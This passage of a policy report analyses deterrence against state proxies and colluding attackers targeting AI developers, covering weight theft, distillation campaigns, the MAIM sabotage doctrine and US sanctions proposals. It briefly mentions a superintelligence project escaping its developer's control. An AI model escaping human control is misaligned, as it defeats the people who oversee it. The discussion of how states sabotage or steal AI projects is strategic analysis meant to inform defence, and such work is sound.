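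Governments also advertise their ability to retaliate, but they have difficulty proving it because a cyber weapon usually stops working once its target has seen it. *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2019) examines whether unproven claims can still deter. It reduces the model by Baliga and his colleagues to one attacker and gives the defender either a strong or a weak ability to retaliate.

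Complete honesty is impossible in the model because, if attackers believed every claim, a weak defender would often gain by pretending to be strong, and a strong one would sometimes gain by pretending to be weak. But partly honest claims can work, with a strong defender always claiming to be strong and a weak one sometimes bluffing. Under some conditions, this reduces attacks.

Under other conditions, the defender gains even though the attacker attacks more, which Welburn and colleagues call "anti-deterrence". The defender gains because it punishes an innocent party less often and because more of the attacks come when the defender is strong. The result also appears in the final version of the study, *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (2022).

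Suppose, using numbers chosen to satisfy their conditions, that a defender has a 40 per cent chance of being strong, and that a weak one falsely claims to be strong two times in three. A claim of strength is then true only half the time. After making that claim, the defender always retaliates, even if it saw no attack. Threats deter only if restraint protects a state from punishment, and here it doesn't, so the attacker attacks 99 per cent of the time after a claim of strength, compared with 22 per cent after an admission of weakness.

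### Two guilty states at once

The 2020 model fits parallel attacks better than joint ones. It assumes that only one state acts at a time, so only one can be guilty of an attack, and that no attacker's gains or losses depend on what happens to another. The researchers note that the model still applies to simultaneous attacks if their consequences simply add up and each attack produces independent evidence. Two states that happened to break into the same developer separately could meet those conditions, but in a joint operation the same evidence bears on both states.

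When only one state can be guilty, the probabilities of guilt add up to at most 100 per cent, so more suspicion of one state usually means less suspicion of another. A government that had to be more than 50 per cent sure of a state's guilt before punishing it would never punish two states for the same attack. If two states can be guilty together, their probabilities can add up to as much as 200 per cent, so both can exceed 50 per cent.

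The following extension is this report's own. Let p_J be the rate at which A and B attack together, while p_A and p_B are the rates at which each attacks alone. Suppose the evidence looks the same in all three cases and there are no false alarms. Suspicion of B is then

(p_B + p_J) / (p_A + p_B + p_J).

| Situation | A alone | B alone | Together | Suspicion of A | Suspicion of B | Benefit needed to punish B |
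|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No joint attacks | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| No joint attacks, A more active | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 75% | 25% | 0.75 |
| Some joint attacks | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 60% | 60% | 0.40 |
| Some joint attacks, A more active alone | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 78% | 33% | 0.67 |
| A more active, but only together with B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 78% | 78% | 0.22 |

In the last two rows, A is equally active and equally suspect. A's additional attacks make B much safer if A carries them out alone, and much less safe if B takes part. In general, additional attacks by A raise suspicion of B only if the percentage B takes part in is higher than the current percentage suspicion of B. If that suspicion is 50 per cent, B would have to take part in more than half of them.

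Known cooperation between China, Russia, Iran and North Korea is far below that level. If B took part in 2 per cent of A's additional attacks, the share used earlier as a working figure for joint attempts, suspicion of B in the original example would fall to 26 per cent instead of 25. The sheltering effect is therefore almost unchanged for these four states. It could be weaker or reversed for a Chinese government that suspects the United States and a close ally.

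The same formula applies to a criminal gang and a state that hires it. Here the overlap can be large, so a rise in the gang's thefts may make the state more suspect. Using proxies also seems to soften the public's reaction to a state only a little. *Do Proxies Provide Plausible Deniability?* describes experiments in three surveys of Americans, in which the use of proxies had only a modest effect on reactions to hypothetical attacks by Chinese, Russian and Iranian actors. A government with secret evidence and a fear of escalation may react differently from a survey respondent.

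### Side payments and punishing both

Joint operations also change what the attackers stand to gain. To extend the example, suppose A can steal a developer's weights only by using access that B controls. The weights are worth 0.9 to A and 0.1 to B, and each state has a 40 per cent chance of being punished, which would mean a loss of 1. B would not help without something in return, because its gain of 0.1 is less than its expected loss of 0.4.

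But A can pay B 0.35, in money or technology, to take part. That leaves A with 0.9 − 0.35 − 0.4 = 0.15 and B with 0.1 + 0.35 − 0.4 = 0.05, so both now prefer the theft to doing nothing. If such payments are possible, two states can find a deal whenever their combined gain (here 1.0) exceeds their combined expected punishment (0.8).

To prevent the deal, the government has to raise the combined punishment above 1.0, which it could do by raising either state's chance of punishment from 40 to 70 per cent. It can therefore concentrate on whichever partner is easier to identify or to hurt, even if that partner wants the weights less. This applies the advice about the most deterrable adversary to a partnership. Rival intelligence services may also struggle to enforce a payment, so some profitable deals would fail without any threat.

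The calculation changes if A will carry out the theft with or without B's help and the evidence will look the same either way. Helping then adds nothing to B's risk, so B might do it for a very small payment.

Punishing both states whenever either is guilty would not solve this. The government would punish B for A's thefts whether or not B helped, so B might as well help and take a share of the proceeds. Like the attacker in the example from Welburn and colleagues, B would gain nothing from restraint. To deter B from helping, the government needs evidence that separates a helper from a bystander, such as proof that B deliberately handed over access.

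Punishing both states can also mean punishing a victim of the attacker. After the Turla takeover, a government that punished every state whose tools appeared in an attack would have punished Iran for a Russian operation.

### Models of colluding attackers

Recent models of deterrence still tend to have one attacker. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling* (2026) describes a state that assesses a defender's ability to detect and attribute an attack before deciding whether to launch it. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) includes a coalition of defenders and examines which voting rules would make their threat to a single adversary most effective.

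Computer scientists have studied colluding attackers in security games, a type of model that police and coast guards use to plan patrols. In *Coalitional security games* (2016), Guo, An and colleagues modelled attackers who can form a coalition only if they are linked through a network of communication or trust, and a defender who can spend resources to cut links. The best links to cut are in general very hard to compute, even approximately, but their algorithm found good solutions for realistic examples. For attacks on AI developers, cutting a link might mean arresting an access broker or closing a forum where criminals and intelligence services trade.

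Coordination between attackers does not always affect the outcome. In *Connected Subgraph Defense Games* (2019), several attackers hide in a network, each wanting only to avoid capture, and the equilibria are the same whether or not they coordinate. The result is a poor guide to proxied theft, because the attackers in the model have nothing to give one another, while a criminal with a foothold can share it with an intelligence service that has the skill to use it.

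*Toward Addressing Collusion among Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Gholami, Wilder and colleagues, 2016) examines ways to break up collusion by appealing to each attacker's self-interest. In its experiments, people were far from rational when deciding whether to collude, and defences that allowed for this worked better than those designed against perfectly rational opponents. The paper links this behaviour partly to a dislike of unequal outcomes. If officials share that dislike, B might reject the deal above, even though it would profit, because A would make three times as much. These results are a reason to test defences against imperfectly rational partners, but intelligence services negotiate with more care and higher stakes than experimental subjects, so the results are not grounds for expecting partnerships to fail.

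## Whether deterrence proposals for AI assume one adversary

A policy designed to deter one hostile state may not work if that state uses a proxy or a partner. An analyst can test for this by asking whom the policy names, whether anyone has to identify the attacker, and what happens if a proxy acts or two states act together. Most of the proposals below aim to protect AI developers, but the best-known one relies on states being able to attack them.

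### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage a rival's project if it comes close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that had superintelligence alone might dominate all the others, and a state that lost control of it might endanger everyone. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other.

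The threat is meant to work in steps:

1. States watch one another's AI projects, at first mainly through spying.
2. If a project starts to look dangerous, a rival damages it covertly, for example by spoiling a training run.
3. If the project continues, the rival moves on to open cyberattacks, then to missile strikes on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities.
4. A government that expects all this holds back, or accepts inspections.

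Under MAIM, the possible attackers deter the developer's government, whereas normally that government would deter them with threats.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not assume a single adversary. They say a project is in danger if any rival finds its risks unacceptable, and they refer to "multilateral maiming". Their critics narrowed the debate to two countries. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* assumes, to make the argument easier to follow, that China would be threatening the United States. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) sets aside cases in which a third country makes the threat.

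Additional rivals strengthen the threat against an AI project, but they also make peace less stable, because any of them could attack a harmless project by mistake. Suppose three rivals each have an independent 30 per cent chance of disabling a project. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7^3, or 66 per cent. If each also has a 5 per cent chance per year of making such a mistaken attack, the chance of at least one is 14 per cent per year. These figures are invented, but the effect does not depend on them.

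Hendrycks and colleagues treat the theft of weights as one of the milder steps a state might take against a rival's project. A commenter defending MAIM on Wildeford and Delaney's article explained that theft belongs among these steps because the gap between the two states is what makes a project threatening, and theft narrows it.

For terrorists and other "rogue actors", Hendrycks and colleagues rely on nonproliferation instead of deterrence, meaning that they want to keep dangerous AI out of these actors' hands. They also consider it implausible that a developer could become secure against a superpower. A developer that followed this reasoning would try to keep out criminals and accept that leading states could get in. Neither part of this plan covers a criminal gang working for a state. Such a gang might use the state's exploits against a network built to stop criminals, and it might sell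 the weights to the rogue actors that nonproliferation is supposed to exclude.

### The critics and the replies

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that states could agree on which AI development should trigger an attack, because AI improves gradually, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. MIRI adds that a foreign government would have to judge capabilities that developers cannot reliably predict in their own models. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that observing a rival's progress is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge.

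Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without human help is a clear enough red line. They think this would take months or years to produce superintelligence, so rivals would have time to react. They also argue that vague threats can deter. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down its power grid. The intact grid is weak evidence that vague threats work, since other states may have had different reasons to leave it alone. Vagueness also becomes riskier with more rivals, because Russia may not share an understanding that the United States and China have reached about where the line is.

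The second dispute is over how much sabotage achieves. MIRI expects it to delay a project without stopping it, because developers can restore a damaged model from a saved version. It notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued more slowly. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) adds that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so the threat gives it little reason to stop.

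Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if a rival keeps racing. The rival has to spend money on protection instead of research, and if it refuses to negotiate, it reveals its intentions. They do not show that these effects would stop a government that thinks its survival depends on winning.

Several saboteurs could cause a longer delay than one if each damaged something different. Stuxnet, the closest precedent for covertly sabotaging an AI project, was a joint operation. A Chinese project that worried the United States and its allies would therefore face a more credible joint threat than an American project that worried China and Russia, which have no known record of hacking together.

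### Who would face retaliation

The threat of retaliation can also deter attackers. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might decide that sabotaging an American project is too dangerous. They also list unclear attribution among MAIM's weaknesses. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because sabotage disrupts a project even if no one learns who did it.

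The reply is right about the damage. Poor attribution even makes the threat of sabotage more credible, because the saboteur has less retaliation to fear. Two states working together would benefit most, since the victim might suspect both but be unable to prove either's part. However, the victim might retaliate against the wrong country. It could have many suspects. Hendrycks and Khoja expect even allies to be gravely concerned about a project that might escape its developer's control.

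But Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to use early, limited attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. For that to work, the victim does need to know who attacked and why. If a gang spoiled a training run and left a ransom note, the developer's government might see only a crime and carry on. A state that used a proxy would have to claim the attack, at least privately, and so give up some of the deniability the proxy provided. A third country could also spoil an American training run in the hope that Washington would mistake it for a warning from Beijing.

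MAIM also conflicts with better security. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, a dangerously unstable situation. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

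A developer can avoid part of this conflict by limiting outgoing data. This makes weights hard to copy but does not protect a data centre's cooling system or power supply, so rivals could still disrupt the project. However, it would also remove theft, one of their milder options, and a state that had counted on stealing the model might turn to sabotage sooner.

Other researchers want to make attacks less attractive without threatening attacks of their own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry resilient enough to deter conflict. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Mazarr frames the problem as one between the United States and China. Resilience would also work against other attackers, but restraint would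 work only if they agreed to it too.

### American policy on distillation

American policy in 2026 has focused on distillation by Chinese companies. On 23 April the White House published a memorandum accusing foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation campaigns, as PBS (2026) reported. The government promised to share information with American AI companies, help them coordinate, and explore ways to hold those entities accountable.

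The memorandum named no companies. According to Defense One (2026), Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who signed it, wrote separately that the campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxies". Kratsios almost certainly meant accounts and relays, so the phrase is not evidence that a state hired anyone.

A day earlier, a committee of the House of Representatives had advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains how the bill would work:

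1. Within 180 days, the government identifies the companies that copied American models and the resellers that supplied them with fraudulent accounts.
2. It also documents any material help from governments of "countries of concern".
3. It publishes a list of the attackers.
4. Officials vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to foreign organisations.
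5. The president may also block their property, but does not have to.

This design suits commercial copying by intermediaries because the government can penalise a company or reseller without proving that a state gave orders. The government still has to look for evidence of state help. Because the sanctions are optional, the president has room to bargain and could decide not to punish a company that stopped.

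Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* proposes penalties in three phases, aimed at DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The US government would first put the companies on the Entity List. It would then stop American cloud providers from selling them computing power for AI training, and sanction the resellers and individual employees involved. Finally, it would block the companies' property and threaten foreign cloud providers that kept serving them. The article acknowledges that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals, and that listed Chinese companies have set up unlisted subsidiaries within weeks. A US rule that would have automatically covered majority-owned subsidiaries was suspended until November 2026 under a trade truce.

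*AI Distillation Attacks*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends that the White House add specific accountability measures and address the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. That link may also make penalties less effective, because a company that cannot buy enough chips has more reason to copy someone else's model.

### Has the pressure worked?

The public figures show little sign that accusations deterred the companies. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting about 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these, leaving roughly 3 million for the other two. Just Security reports that the day after the April memorandum, the State Department told American diplomats to warn other governments about all three companies and sent Beijing a formal message. Yet between May and July, Anthropic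 counted about 35 million exchanges by Moonshot and DeepSeek.

The two sets of figures cover different periods, and Anthropic may have become better at detecting the campaigns. The figures also do not show how much copying would have occurred without the warnings. But they are hard to reconcile with a strong deterrent effect.

Z.AI is a partial test of whether the Entity List deters distillation. The United States listed the company in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, and seventeen months later the company was distilling Claude. Given the reason for the listing, Z.AI could not have got off the list just by leaving Claude alone, so a penalty tied to the distillation campaigns might work better. Still, the case is a reason to doubt that the first of the three proposed phases would achieve much by itself.

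### Whether to concentrate on China

An analysis published by Fudan University described the April memorandum as part of a new round of technology controls and attributed it to American unease about China's progress in AI. The policy centres on China, but its wording is broader. The bill refers to countries of concern in the plural, and The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports that a presidential memorandum signed in June 2026 orders the protection of frontier models from theft by "foreign adversaries".

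It makes sense to concentrate on China when deterring distillation. All six companies that American agencies accused in September are based there, and a government needs evidence about particular companies before it can penalise them. Spreading the same investigators across four countries would produce weaker cases against the companies doing most of the copying.

The same focus on China would be a defect in deterring weight theft and sabotage. Russia and North Korea have capable hackers and a record of using criminals or committing crimes themselves. If the United States habitually blamed China, these states could attack at less risk, as the formal model of deterrence predicts. The distillation bill would also be of little use against such attacks, because it deals with copying through a model's answers. Existing American cyber sanctions, which cover some hacking for commercial advantage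 from any country, would be a better basis for punishing a gang that stole weights.

Governments could avoid most of the problem by basing their threats on conduct. A warning could cover anyone who steals model weights, pays for the theft or knowingly accepts a copy later, including allies of the thief or sponsor. It would not need to name countries, and investigators could still spend most of their time on China.

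The table applies the four questions to the main proposals. It includes the measures against Russian proxies that Chatham House evaluated.

| Proposal | Whom it names | Must anyone identify the attacker? | If a proxy acts | If two states act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Any state whose AI project frightens a rival | Not to do damage, but the victim must know whom to answer | Sabotage may look like ordinary crime | The threat is stronger, and retaliation may hit the wrong state |
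| AGI Rideout | Mainly rival states | No | Resilience still helps | Resilience helps if it can withstand their combined means |
| April 2026 memorandum | Foreign entities, mainly in China | For penalties, but not for better defences | Penalties could reach it directly | No specific measure |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Companies and account resellers | Yes, but not the state behind them | Covers resellers and records state help | Would treat each company separately |
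| Three-phase sanctions | Three Chinese companies and their helpers | Yes, but not the state behind them | Penalises resellers in the second phase | Could reach foreign cloud providers, but not a partner government |
| Measures against Russian proxies | Hackers, companies and their suppliers | Usually the person or the server, not the state | Designed for this case | Can hit suppliers that both states' hackers use |

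### Options that need less attribution

Threats of punishment may become less useful as AI improves. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that an aggressor is deterred only if it thinks it might get caught, and that AI may make it impossible to attribute attacks with confidence. Governments and developers have several options that depend less on knowing which state was responsible.

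**Deterrence by denial** relies on good defences, which work against a state, its proxy and its partner without the defender having to tell them apart. Ukraine provides the best large-scale evidence. Hakmeh and colleagues conclude that Russian hacking failed to achieve the strategic effects Moscow expected, partly because Ukraine had improved its defences since 2014 and had extensive Western help. Russian hackers then focused more on gathering battlefield intelligence, for example by breaking into soldiers' phones, though the length of the war also encouraged this change. Russia could still do serious damage, as in 2023, when a cyberattack temporarily disabled Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest telephone company.

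Among AI developers, stronger safeguards led Z.AI to give up on one Claude model and copy others instead. In both cases the attackers kept attacking but changed their aims or targets. A developer that improves its own security may therefore push attackers towards a less secure competitor, whose model could be almost as valuable.

**Holding the host state answerable.** A government can demand that another state act against criminals on its territory without proving that the state directs them. It can do so as a matter of policy, even if the two disagree about whether international law requires such action. The evidence that this works is mixed. Russia made arrests after Operation Endgame but spared prominent ransomware suspects. Pressure can also produce a real change that lasts only until the state finds a less visible way to get what it wants. Chinese hacking fell after the 2015 agreement,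 but only until contractors took up the work.

This option also depends on the host having something to lose. North Korea, already under heavy sanctions, has less to fear from another accusation than China does.

Police can disrupt attackers' infrastructure by seizing servers without determining which government benefits from them. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized the domains behind QScan and QTRouter, the scanning platform and relay network of the Chinese contractor group QTFY. Lee explains that the scanner's many machines reported to central domains. Losing a few domains could therefore disable much of the system, regardless of which client a break-in was for.

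Hakmeh and colleagues found some evidence that ransomware activity fell significantly after operations against the servers and financial networks that gangs depend on. One such operation, Cronos, disrupted the LockBit gang. This is the most direct evidence that any of these options reduces attacks by proxies. However, many groups soon rebuilt, joined successor groups or turned to other crimes, such as identity theft. Hakmeh and colleagues conclude that such measures have brought tactical gains without degrading the proxies' overall capabilities.

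Its main explanation is that governments often pursue individual groups and leave their suppliers in business. It recommends combining prosecutions with sanctions that several countries impose at once on hosting companies and other infrastructure providers. For AI developers, this could mean shutting down resellers of fraudulent accounts as well as banning the accounts. Targeting suppliers would also help against two states whose hackers rent from the same company, even if nobody could establish whether the states were cooperating.

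Disruption may become less effective as attackers automate their work. Lee reports that the Taiwanese security company TeamT5 saw Chinese state-affiliated groups more than double their volume of attacks after automating reconnaissance and malware development with DeepSeek and other open models. Groups that can write new tools faster may also be quicker to replace tools they lose to disruption.

**Driving wedges between partners.** In their CSIS study, Shah and Sherman suggest that the United States could use cyber and influence operations, along with diplomatic and military pressure, to increase distrust between Russia and Iran. They also warn against exaggerating how closely the two countries' hackers work together. If the hackers cooperate little, a campaign to disrupt their cooperation uses people and money that could go towards restricting the trade in drone parts, where the two countries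 do work together.

There is little evidence that attempts to divide adversaries work. Exposing the Turla takeover did not stop Russia and Iran from signing their 2021 cyber agreement, and there was no known sharing of hacking tools between them for the exposure to end.

Dividing a state from its own proxies may be easier. The Iranian hackers who helped ransomware gangs seem to have hidden this work from their government, and the FBI's public advisory exposed it. A contractor that keeps copies of what it steals, or sells the same access twice, could be exposed in the same way. The information released should be true, because investigators in other countries might mistake forged evidence of betrayal for real evidence, which would make later attacks harder to attribute.
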